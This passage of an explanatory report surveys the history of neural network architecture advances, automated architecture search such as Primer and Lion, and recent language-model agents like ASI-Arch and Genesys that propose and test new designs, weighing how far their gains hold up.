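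Two refinements to the transformer are useful even though they do little to lower a small model's loss. The first rescales the queries and keys. When a large model is trained, attention scores can grow so large, even after division by the square root of $d$, that training becomes unstable. Rescaling prevents this, but small models don't have the problem, so their loss barely changes. The second refinement lets several heads share the same keys and values. It doesn't lower the loss either, but the chip fetches much less from memory for each new token, which makes it practical for the model to handle far longer texts.

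SwiGLU doesn't fit. It is a change to the feed-forward layer, which Shazeer published in 2020 and which many leading open models now use. Instead of setting negative numbers to zero, SwiGLU multiplies the vector by two tables of weights and lets one result control how much of the other gets through:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \odot xV\big)\,W_2$$

Swish is a smooth curve that mostly suppresses negative numbers. Shazeer tried several variants of this kind, including SwiGLU, and found that they lowered loss a little for the same compute. He offered no explanation, attributing their success to "divine benevolence". No one had identified a limitation that SwiGLU was meant to fix.

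It was also a small gain, and trial and error may generally produce smaller improvements than diagnosing what limits existing designs. But this pattern could partly reflect hindsight, because once a design has succeeded, it is easy to say that whatever it does well was the main thing earlier designs lacked. Residual networks succeeded even though their inventors and later teachers disagreed about the underlying fault, and the transformer improved when its designers removed parts they had expected to need.

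### A machine in each role

Choosing which problem to work on looks more feasible for AI systems than doubts about their ability to ask good questions suggest. Nearly all of these limits showed up in measurements, such as shrinking gradients, higher error in deeper networks, and idle chips. An AI agent with access to a lab's training records could find faults like these. Deciding how radically to respond is harder. Jones has asked how much time researchers would have spent improving recurrent networks if they had known something like the transformer was around the corner.

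The history also suggests that AI agents could propose new designs. Someone who knew the literature could have come up with residual connections, multiple heads and attention without recurrence separately, and an agent knows more of the literature than any person. An agent can also routinely delete each part of a network in turn, which people do less often than they should. But deletion alone wouldn't have turned a 2015 translation network into the transformer. Without its recurrent layers, the network would have had no way to combine the words of a sentence, so someone first had to add another way to do it.

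An AI system would have helped most with testing. Parmar tried countless model variants, while Kaiser and Gomez spent long days building the software. Agents already do this kind of work well.

An AI agent would have recognized some past advances more easily than others. Attention and residual connections produced large gains in a direct comparison, so an agent would have noticed them. An agent that ranked small models by loss would have missed the rescaling of queries and keys. Mixture of experts and fast weights couldn't be judged until hardware improved. A machine has an advantage with such ideas because it could retest thousands of forgotten designs whenever chips improve, which few people would devote a career to. But if it were told to find whatever runs best on the GPUs it has, it would be more exposed to Hooker's hardware lottery than any human.

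### Six cases

These six cases are all successes. For every success like the residual network, many designs failed even though their inventors had also diagnosed a limit and combined known parts. Without counting those failures, we can't say that diagnosis or recombination makes success more likely. Six cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, a feature found in only 60% of architecture shifts would appear in all six about 5% of the time.

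The cases are also not independent. Schmidhuber helped develop both the LSTM and a forerunner of residual networks, and Shazeer helped develop both the transformer and the modern mixture of experts. Much of the detail comes from interviews the inventors gave years later, when they knew the outcome. People did all the searching, so the record can show which steps look easy for a machine but not how often a machine would complete all of them. The entries below are rough, especially in the last column, because there is no agreed test for when a field has recognised an idea.

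| Shift | Limit removed | Main precursors | Route | Time to wide recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | Gradients that fade over many steps | Recurrent networks, Hochreiter's 1991 analysis | Theory | Over ten years |
| Attention for translation (2014) | One fixed-size vector for a whole sentence | Paired recurrent networks, attention in image models | Analogy, then trial | One or two years |
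| Residual networks (2015) | Deeper networks that trained worse | LSTM, highway networks | Odd measurement, then reasoning | Months |
| Transformer (2017) | Steps that must run in order | Self-attention, residual connections, layer normalisation | Recombination and much trial | One or two years |
| Mixture of experts (1991, large scale in 2017) | Running cost that rises with every added weight | Combinations of specialised networks | Revival of an old idea | About 30 years from the first proposal |
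| State-space models (2020–2023) | Arithmetic that grows with the square of the text's length | Control theory, recurrent networks | Theory, then simplification | A few years, mostly in hybrids |

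## Automated architecture search before language-model agents

People did all the searching in those six cases. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers, mostly at Google, handed much of that work to programs that tried thousands of designs and kept the best. The programs combined parts that people had chosen, and couldn't read papers or write arbitrary code. The choice of parts often mattered more than the search method.

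Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide automated architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can choose from. The search method picks the next design to try. The evaluation method estimates how good a design is, usually by training it for a while and testing it on data not used in training. If a network has ten layers and each can be one of four kinds, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible designs. Training each for an hour would take one chip about 120 years. A search therefore has to skip most of the designs, evaluate them much faster, or both.

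### Eight hundred GPUs

The modern field began with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and each round of the search went like this:

1. The controller, a small LSTM, outputs a design as a list of tokens. For every layer it picks the height, width and number of filters, the small patterns that an image network slides across a picture. With four options for each, a layer has 64 possible settings.
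2. The program builds that network and trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 images.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 other images. The reward $R$ is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences at the top, so accuracies of 90% and 93% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.80.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log P(\text{design})$$

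Here $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards and $P$ is the probability the controller gave to the design. Choices that led to a better network than usual become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that this took two weeks, which is about 30 years of work for one GPU. The best result had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly better than the 3.74% of a comparable network designed by people, though another human design had reached 3.46%. On its own, the program produced a 15-layer design with an error rate of 5.50%. After the researchers placed two layers that shrink the image at set depths, it found a design with 4.47%, which the researchers reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer.

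Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that an LSTM repeats at every step. On Penn Treebank, a small language benchmark, their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. Replacing the LSTM in Google's translation system with their cell raised the system's score by half a BLEU point.

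The space for this second search held about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, all of them recurrent. Zoph and Le had built in a memory variable copied from the LSTM, and the winning cell looked a lot like an LSTM. Seven months later, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. No amount of compute would have led this search to the transformer, because it wasn't in the space. Google added the winning cell to TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, but the leading language models became transformers and did not use it.

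### Picking at random

By 2019 researchers had greatly reduced the computation the search required. Two well-known methods, ENAS and DARTS, used weight sharing. They trained one large network that contained every candidate, and scored each candidate with that network's weights instead of training it from scratch. Li and Talwalkar estimate that scoring a design for CIFAR-10 took about 48 seconds this way, compared with four hours for full training.

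They then tested how much the sophisticated search methods were adding by comparing them with simpler ones. One simpler method picked designs at random, trained each briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the last two steps. Another picked designs at random and scored them using weights shared among the designs.

| How the design was chosen | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Error, CIFAR-10 |
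|---|---|---|
| At random, stopping weak designs early | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| At random, with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning) | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when retested | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS (gradients) | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| By people | 54.4 | 2.56% |

Random search did about as well as the specialised methods, and human-designed networks did better than both, although the human-designed image network had several times as many weights. Most of these differences are smaller than the random variation between runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own best language search with different random seeds, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5. They also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none provided enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

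Random search can do well only if good designs are common. In the Penn Treebank space, a cell had eight steps, and each step took its input from an earlier step and applied one of four standard functions. That allows 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, cells. Li and Talwalkar scored 2,000 of them in each trial. A sample of that size would include a good cell about 0.2% of the time if one cell in a million were good, and 86% of the time if one in a thousand were. So the people who designed the space probably contributed more than the search did, by leaving out nearly every design that would have failed.

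This finding came from two small benchmarks, so search methods may still matter elsewhere. Zoph and Le had found their controller clearly better than random choice, and a good method should matter most where good designs are rare.

### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a space like that in *AutoML-Zero*. They gave their search 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, but no layers, derivatives or ready-made training method. A candidate was a program with three parts, for setting up its memory, making a prediction and learning from the answer, and the search began with all three empty.

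The system used an evolutionary search. It kept a population of programs, repeatedly picked a few at random, copied the best of those, and changed the copy by adding, removing or altering an instruction. The changed copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. Each processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second because the test problems were tiny.

Only about one random program in ten million was acceptable for fitting a straight-line relationship, even after the team had removed every operation that wasn't needed. Evolutionary search found acceptable programs about five times as efficiently as random search on that problem. On harder problems, random search found none.

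Evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network, including backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients that researchers had popularised in 1986. That test was easier because it used a short list of operations and data labelled by a hidden two-layer network. With the full list and real images, the best evolved program distinguished between pairs of image classes with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by people. The search had also produced several techniques that researchers already used, such as rescaling gradients and adding up the weights from different moments in training.

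The result is remarkable for a program that started with nothing, but it is far short of a transformer. The search space couldn't express convolution, a basic operation in image networks, and evolution had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. No leading model used any of the evolved programs. Real and colleagues presented them as preliminary evidence that such a search was possible, and later projects reused the approach with a better starting point.

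### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used the transformer as the starting point for an automated search. Each design had 14 blocks, and for each block the search could choose the inputs, the type of layer (including attention and various kinds of convolution), the activation function and several other features. This gave about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible designs.

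The search began with a population of copies of the transformer, and its best design had a perplexity of 4.50 on translation, better than the ordinary transformer's 4.75 (lower is better). In a trial that began with random designs instead, the best design at the end of the search scored 5.23, worse than the ordinary transformer.

The team couldn't find a low-compute test that predicted how well a design would translate after full training, so they used the real translation task and saved compute by dropping weak designs early. They trained each design briefly and continued only with those that beat the average of earlier designs. They dropped over 13,000 of the 15,000 designs after this first short run.

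The winning design replaced the lower part of the transformer's blocks with wide convolutions in parallel branches and left the upper part almost unchanged. On English-to-German translation it beat the transformer by 0.7 BLEU at 7 million weights, by 0.5 at 61 million, and by 0.2 at 210 million. So and colleagues suspected that the large version was memorising its training data, and a deeper, narrower version did somewhat better, scoring 29.8 against the previous record of 29.7. Still, an advance like the transformer needs a gain that grows with size, and this one shrank. No leading language model is known to have adopted the design.

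One lasting ingredient of the Evolved Transformer was Swish, an activation function that later became part of SwiGLU. Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had found Swish with an earlier automated search, published in 2017. Through SwiGLU, Swish is probably the most widely used product of automated search in language models, though other researchers had already proposed essentially the same function by hand.

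### Primer

Two years later, a team that included some of the same researchers and Noam Shazeer ran another search with much smaller building blocks. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used basic operations such as adding, taking a logarithm and multiplying matrices. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them.

In this space, 78% of random programs as long as a transformer broke down within five minutes of training, so the team again began with copies of the transformer. The search tested about 25,000 programs, each with around 35 million weights, and ranked them by how well they predicted text after a fixed amount of compute. Fixing the compute let the search accept a change that slowed each training step if the model learned enough from each step to make up for the lost speed.

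Two changes produced most of the improvement. One was to square the output of the feed-forward layer's activation function, so that it became

$$\max(0, x)^2$$

Primer's other change comes just after the network computes its queries, keys and values. It blends each number in a token's query, key and value vectors with the numbers at the same position in the previous two tokens' vectors, which gives attention some local context.

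| Size of model | Compared with | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | original transformer | at least 1.7 |
| 537 million | T5, a 2019 Google transformer | 4.2 |
| 537 million | transformer with SwiGLU and other refinements | 2 |
| 1.9 billion | transformer similar to a small GPT-3 | 3 |

Primer's gains held up in three codebases and on several kinds of chip. When So and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, Primer saved a roughly constant factor of compute. The saving appears to grow if you keep the model the same size and train it for longer, because the weaker design plateaus first. Primer was therefore a good refinement, worth about a factor of 2 over the best transformers of the time, but it didn't change how performance improves with compute.

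After the search, people also did a lot of work to sort the useful changes from the rest. The winning program multiplied some of its values by −1.12, which made no difference. It shared weights between queries and keys, which generally hurt, and it had a much wider feed-forward layer, which helped small models a lot and larger ones less. The researchers tested the program's changes one by one and recommended only the two that helped reliably. Most developers kept SwiGLU, but Nvidia used Primer's squared activation in its Nemotron-4 large language models.

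### Lion

The search that came closest to making a discovery by itself was for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. An optimizer isn't part of the architecture, but a search for an architecture would have used much the same method. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) represented optimizers as short programs made from 45 mathematical functions and started the search from AdamW, the usual choice for large models. As a check, the researchers also tried two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

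The researchers mainly worried that a program could do well on small tests and fail on real tasks. Each candidate program trained a tiny model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the target tasks were over 10,000 times larger. In many runs, the score on the small tests kept rising after performance on a test about 500 times larger had begun to fall. So they put the best programs through a series of larger tests and kept those that still did well.

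They then cut the surviving program down. It calculated a hyperbolic cosine that it never used, and found the sign of a number by dividing it by the square root of its own square. What remained was Lion:

$$u = \text{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) \qquad\qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for a weight and $m$ is a running average of its earlier gradients. AdamW also tracks how large each weight's gradients usually are and uses that to set the step size. Lion moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, apart from a small pull towards zero, so it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

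Lion cut training compute by up to a factor of 5 for some image models and up to a factor of 2 for language models. But Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Lion and AdamW on some large language and image-text data sets. Google used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads, and MosaicML used it to train its open language model MPT-7B in 2023. Most developers who publish their methods have stayed with AdamW or moved to Muon, a newer, human-designed optimizer.

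By the rule used here, Lion can reasonably be called a machine discovery. The search produced the update rule, and recognising its value depended mostly on automated tests, although people chose those tests and tidied up the result. A later and much smaller search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found updates based on the sign of the gradient, which suggests that Lion wasn't a fluke. But people had already published optimizers that use the sign before Lion.

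### Forty changes that people proposed

None of these searches replaced the transformer, and most of their gains were modest, but human researchers had a similar record in the same years. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, most of them designed by people, using the same code and training recipe. Most of the changes brought no real improvement. Narang and colleagues suspected that many had helped only in the particular code and tasks their inventors had used, which would also explain why the most widely used models had adopted so few.

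The exceptions included SwiGLU and a simpler way of rescaling signals between layers. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the test with 20 newer changes, in models of 1.2 billion weights instead of about 220 million, and reached the same conclusion. One change raised the loss by 13%.

By that standard the automated searches did rather well. A handful of projects produced Swish, the squared activation and Lion, and all three ended up in large language models. But the comparison is biased in their favor, because outsiders tested the human changes in a setting their inventors hadn't chosen, whereas most of the numbers for Primer and Lion come from the teams that built them. Researchers are also less likely to publish a search that finds nothing.

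Narang and colleagues also did not test any advance as large as the transformer. They looked at changes to an existing design, which people and programs seem to have been about equally good at making. Their sample did not include the replacement of recurrence, which only people had achieved.

### Why the searches stayed close to home

These searches would probably have missed a new architecture even if their search spaces had contained one, because evolutionary search moves in small steps and keeps the networks that score well at each step. A network halfway between an LSTM and a transformer might be slower and worse than the LSTM, so the search would probably drop it. A search that starts from the transformer has the same difficulty reaching a very different architecture.

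The tests were also too small to reveal some of the transformer's faults. Primer's search used texts of 64 tokens. At that length, comparing tokens with one another accounts for only about 2% of the arithmetic in a block 512 numbers wide, and the rest is multiplication by weights. A design that removed attention's quadratic scaling would have saved almost no arithmetic, so the search would not have favoured it for that. On texts of 100,000 tokens, the same design could have been the search's most important discovery.

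The searches also used modest amounts of compute. Finding the Evolved Transformer took roughly 1,400 chip-days, Primer about 1,100 and Lion about 3,000. Testing Primer at 1.9 billion weights took about 3,000 chip-days per model, on chips two generations newer, so a single test run used more compute than the search that produced the design. Nobody knows what the same methods would have found with a thousand times as much compute.

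The record is good evidence that a program can find useful refinements in a search space that people have defined, especially if it starts from a strong human design. It also suggests that widening the space isn't enough, because good designs quickly become too rare to find by small random changes. It is much weaker evidence about language models that write their own code. These models have been trained on text about convolutions, state-space layers and failed attempts to replace attention. They can make several changes at once when the changes depend on each other, and they don't need a person to list the possible parts.

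Having a language model decide what to search through may remove the main bottleneck in automated architecture search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (July 2026), Jeong, Kim and Kim had a language model design a network for each of 17 tasks and then define the options for an ordinary evolutionary search, a job people had always done. The model's first designs already beat the best published results on 10 of the tasks. Its designs improved quickly and then stopped improving, but the evolutionary search could still improve them on most tasks. The networks were small, and the tasks had little to do with language.

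## What language-model agents have designed since 2025

Since 2025, several teams have had language models read papers, propose new architectures and write the code for them. These agents have produced well over two thousand working designs. A few have narrowly beaten respectable human designs in small models, but no developer of a leading model has said it uses any of the agents' designs.

### One turn of the loop

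ASI-Arch, built mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a good example of how such a system works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, set it to improve DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. Like Schmidhuber's network of 1991, DeltaNet keeps its memory in a table $W$ of fixed size and adds something to it for every token. But it first looks up what the table already returns for the new key, and writes in only the difference:

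$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token corrects the table. New content can then replace old content under the same key instead of piling up on top of it. One turn of ASI-Arch's loop goes like this:

1. The system picks one of its ten best designs so far as a parent and four others for reference. It also looks up three notes that bear on the weaknesses of earlier designs. The team had condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into roughly 150 such notes.
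2. A language model writes a reason for a new layer and the code for it in one pass. When one model plans and another codes, the code tends to drift away from the plan.
3. Other models reject the proposal if it is nearly the same as an earlier one, if its computation grows too fast with the length of the text, or if its mask lets later tokens leak.
4. The system trains a network of 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and tries to fix it.
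5. The system scores the trained network against DeltaNet.
6. A language model compares the result with those of the design's parent and siblings, works out which change probably helped, and files a short report for later rounds.

ASI-Arch repeated this loop 1,773 times. People chose the problem, the tests and the papers. In a later trial, notes compiled by GPT-5.5 replaced the papers people had chosen. After 120 results, the best design scored about as well as in a run with the human selection, so people may no longer need to choose the papers.

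### A third of the score is taste

The score in step 5 has three equal parts:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\big]$$

The first two parts measure how far the design improves on DeltaNet's loss and benchmark results. The function σ converts each improvement into a number between 0 and 1, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The third part is a language model's mark for qualities such as simplicity, efficiency and originality. Xu and colleagues calibrated this judge by setting DeltaNet at 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor with a forget gate, at 10. With the usual form of σ, a design that only equalled DeltaNet on loss and benchmarks would score about 0.48 overall if the judge gave it a 5, and 0.67 if the judge gave it a 10.

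A language model's opinion of a design's elegance is weak evidence that the design is good, but in this case the benchmarks may have been the worse guide. In the team's final comparison, Gated DeltaNet averaged 50.5 over 14 benchmarks, below DeltaNet's 51.0. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 nevertheless uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Choosing by benchmark average would have ruled out a design that a major developer went on to use, whereas the full marks that people had assigned it look about right.

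The result also depended on two of the 14 benchmarks. Without them, Gated DeltaNet would have had the better average. On one of the two, every score is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests the test had only 120 questions. Gated DeltaNet also predicted text better than DeltaNet on both measures.

Two of ASI-Arch's safety rules matter more when the goal is a large advance, because they save a lot of compute by excluding the most surprising designs. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that information is leaking from later tokens. Nearly all such results probably are leaks, but a huge advance would look the same. The rule probably hasn't excluded a real advance so far. In a later run DeltaNet's loss was 4.39, which puts the limit at about 3.95, and the best design reached 4.10. The system also stops any run that trains at less than half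 DeltaNet's speed, and a layer unlike anything engineers have tuned for GPUs could easily be that slow at first.

### The "AlphaGo moment"

Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet in the first test. Xu and colleagues tried about 150 of these in models with 340 million weights and called 105 of them state of the art. Five went on to a final test with 1.3 billion weights and 15 billion tokens of text. The best of the five averaged 52.0 on the 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for the human-designed Mamba2. Before rounding, the agents' best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet and Mamba2 gained 0.34, so the team describes the agents' gain as nearly three times the human one.

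The gain is probably real, because the same design also had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text, 15.8 against DeltaNet's 17.0 and Mamba2's 16.7. But it is small. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used to guide the search and only 0.29 on six new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40% more memory. In the time a finalist took to train on its 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. Engineers might close some of the speed gap by writing faster code for the new layers. The comparison didn't include an ordinary transformer, so it doesn't show whether any of these designs is better than one.

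"AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" (2025) presented ASI-Arch as artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared its designs to AlphaGo's Move 37. In an online thread of the same name, Jimmc414 thought the paper might be nearly as important as the one that introduced the transformer, if others could reproduce it. Another commenter, yorwba, replied that if this were a breakthrough like AlphaGo's, somebody else would have been impressed enough to make the comparison. A post called *ASI-ARCH* seems fair in describing the paper's tone as "pure hype" but the system as a powerful tool for small teams.

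In the first version, Xu and colleagues also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of winning designs had grown in a nearly straight line with the number of experiments. But a count of designs that beat a fixed baseline will grow that way whenever the success rate is steady, as the number of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. To show that discovery scales with compute, they would need to show that the best design keeps improving, and by a worthwhile amount. They have since retitled the paper and removed its references to superintelligence and Move 37, but they still present the straight line as evidence that "breakthroughs grow steadily with compute".

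Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the ideas in every design by origin. About half came from the papers, 38% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10% were original. Only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 winning designs were original. The winners mostly use gates and convolutions to mix several kinds of short-range and long-range memory in proportions that depend on the text. The transformer was largely a recombination too, so recombining ideas doesn't count against these designs. But the transformer removed a major part of the older design, while ASI-Arch's winners mostly add paths and gates to DeltaNet.

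The system drew general rules from its 105 winners, and these rules also improved three other human-designed architectures at 340 million weights. Scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA is similar in structure to DeltaNet and had the lowest starting score.

### Genesys and the best of five

Genesys, from the Allen Institute for AI, has trained more designs than any other such project except ASI-Arch. It stores each design as a tree, a representation borrowed from genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025, *Language Modeling by Language Models*). A transformer block, for example, splits into attention and a feed-forward layer, and each of these can split into smaller units. About 75% of the time, an agent mutated a design by rewriting one branch. It crossed two designs by merging their branches about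 20% of the time and started afresh about 5%. The search began with five human designs: a GPT-style transformer, Mamba2, RWKV, RetNet and TTT.

One agent searches a library of 297 papers and proposes a change, and another reviews the proposal sceptically until it is good enough. A group of agents then writes the code one unit at a time, and the tree helps most at this step. If a model produces valid code with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average. If a design has six units and the model gets each right half the time, writing the whole design at once takes 64 attempts on average. Writing one unit at a time, and keeping each unit once it works, takes two short attempts per unit, or 12 in total. In the team's tests, asking for a whole design directly produced valid code about 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the full method.

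Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. Its budget allowed about 1,000 training runs at 14 million weights and fewer at each larger size, ending with five models of 350 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens. Cheng and colleagues report that at 350 million weights, the best designs beat the human designs on 6 of 9 common benchmarks.

That figure compares the best of five agent designs with the best of five human designs on each benchmark. If the two groups were equally good, the agent designs would win about 4.5 of the 9 benchmarks by chance. No single agent design beat all the human ones on more than three benchmarks. After more than a thousand designs, Genesys had roughly equalled the transformer it started from. The best of the five agent designs, a transformer with modified attention, averaged 61.81, against 61.78 for the ordinary transformer. The other four averaged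 less than both the transformer and Mamba2.

Its results are more encouraging about whether agents learn from experiments. The team ran the system again without showing it any experimental results. After 500 designs, the average fitness of its population had risen by 1.7%, compared with 5.9% for the full system. Removing the literature did less harm. After 300 designs, fitness had risen by 3.4%, compared with 4.1% for the full system. The agents were evidently using the experimental results and not just recombining ideas from papers.

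### Arranging layers and inventing them

Agents have done better against the transformer when they arranged known layers instead of inventing new ones. Pepe, Lin and colleagues tested both approaches in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (2026). In the first, called AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to combine basic operations in models with only millions of weights. The team then scaled the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This gave 14 architectures, some transformers and the rest hybrids with Mamba layers.

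At 1 billion weights, the best transformer variant improved accuracy by 2.4% over the design of Llama 3.2, a small transformer that Meta released in 2024, and the best hybrid improved it by 3.8%. Pepe and colleagues also report that one of their transformers "scales 54% faster" than Llama 3.2. If that held for large models, it would be the most important result in this line of work, because hardly any refinement to the transformer has changed how performance improves with compute. But the largest of the three model sizes was less than nine times the smallest, and Llama 3.2 is a weak baseline by 2026 standards. The agents' best-scaling hybrid scaled 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a more recent human-designed hybrid from Nvidia.

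In the second approach, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms from scratch for texts whose distant parts are connected. They came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two tests. This fits the rest of the record, but it doesn't prove that agents are worse at invention, because they faced a harder comparison, with the best human designs rather than a standard model.

AgentNAS, the system from Jeong and colleagues, uses a language model to set the options for an evolutionary search. It got the best result on 11 of 17 small tasks, with at most 320 designs per task. On one of them, classifying images projected onto a sphere, the language model's own best design had an error rate of 45.1%, and the evolutionary search cut that to 38.7% by swapping modules and adding extra normalisation. For seven tasks the team hid the subject from the model, which had to work from the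 shape of the data and whatever it could find by inspecting the files. It still did well, so it wasn't just recalling a well-known network for each problem. But every network had to fit on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and the tasks cover a wide range of problems but don't test how the designs perform at larger scale.

### Karpathy's overnight runs

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent one file that trains a small transformer. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses the same set-up, gives the model's size as about 50 million weights. The agent can change anything in the file, including the architecture, but not the data or the test. It runs about 12 experiments an hour and decides which changes to keep based only on bits per byte,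 which is pretraining loss measured per byte of text instead of per token.

In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. Together they made training 11% faster when applied to a larger but still small model (Fortune, 2026). *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each change therefore saved about 0.6% on average. Karpathy himself had cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, or 9%, in one week that winter, according to the public leaderboard of nanochat, his project for training such models. Those gains came earlier and were presumably easier.

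A second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. This time Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible. The agent made some real changes to the architecture, including a new skip connection. It had found these ideas in human work, built them and shown that they helped, which is useful, but it had not come up with them itself.

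METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set in the contest between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of them were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as a new idea. One of these agents found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since recent human records look much the same. But no agent's entry has been used as widely as the Muon optimizer, which a person invented for this contest and developers have since used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

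Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tests originality more directly. The company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 compete in a branch of the contest in which the architecture is fixed and only the optimizer and related settings can change. They made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990, mostly by combining tricks that people had published, some of them during the runs. Before Claude set that record, the company tried a phase in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The agents generated many ideas in that phase, but none improved on the baseline.

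Prime Intellect also saw the agents drop promising methods without first adjusting the learning rate, even though a poor learning rate can make a good method look bad. The agents kept adding parts and rarely tried removing any. When the company had Claude prune its best recipe, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. The transformer's designers had also found that removing parts helped. This weakness seems easy to fix by instructing the agents to delete each part in turn. Their failure under the novelty rule is more serious, although it comes from a single trial, about optimizers, with models from the spring of 2026.

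### Nine targets

Newer models have done better, and the target they are given matters a lot. In October, Chen, Ge and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a variant of Karpathy's set-up (*Auto-Research Arena*, 2026). They set nine separate targets, such as the fewest weights, the least training text or the fastest output, instead of asking for the lowest loss. Each design had to keep its loss below a limit set slightly above the starting model's loss. Each search had 100 ten-minute experiments.

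Agents told to minimise the number of weights cut them from 50.3 million to as few as 13.2 million. One way was to run the text through the same block several times, with a learned adjustment for each pass. Human researchers are also working on this design, called a looped transformer, and the adjustment closely resembles one in a recent human paper. An agent told only to lower the loss would have had little reason to try looping, because it saves weights without necessarily improving predictions. As with the LSTM, the target largely determines which architectures an agent will find, and people set all nine targets.

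The discoveries were also useful in combination. Chen and colleagues gave all of them to a new search aimed at better predictions, then trained the resulting model for an hour. Its loss was 2.544, against 2.617 for the original model with the same compute, which means it typically gave the right token about 8% more probability. Elaborate ways of organising agents mattered less than one might expect. A plain search that tried one change at a time and kept whatever helped came second overall with both models, ahead of several systems that used teams of agents or trees of hypotheses.

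### Cleaner text and faster chips

The largest gains from agents so far have been outside architecture. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to ASI-Arch that also works on training data and reinforcement learning. For architecture, it repeats the ASI-Arch scores but lists 100 billion training tokens, while the earlier paper lists 15 billion. The earlier figure is a better fit for the training run, which had 30,000 steps of half a million tokens each.

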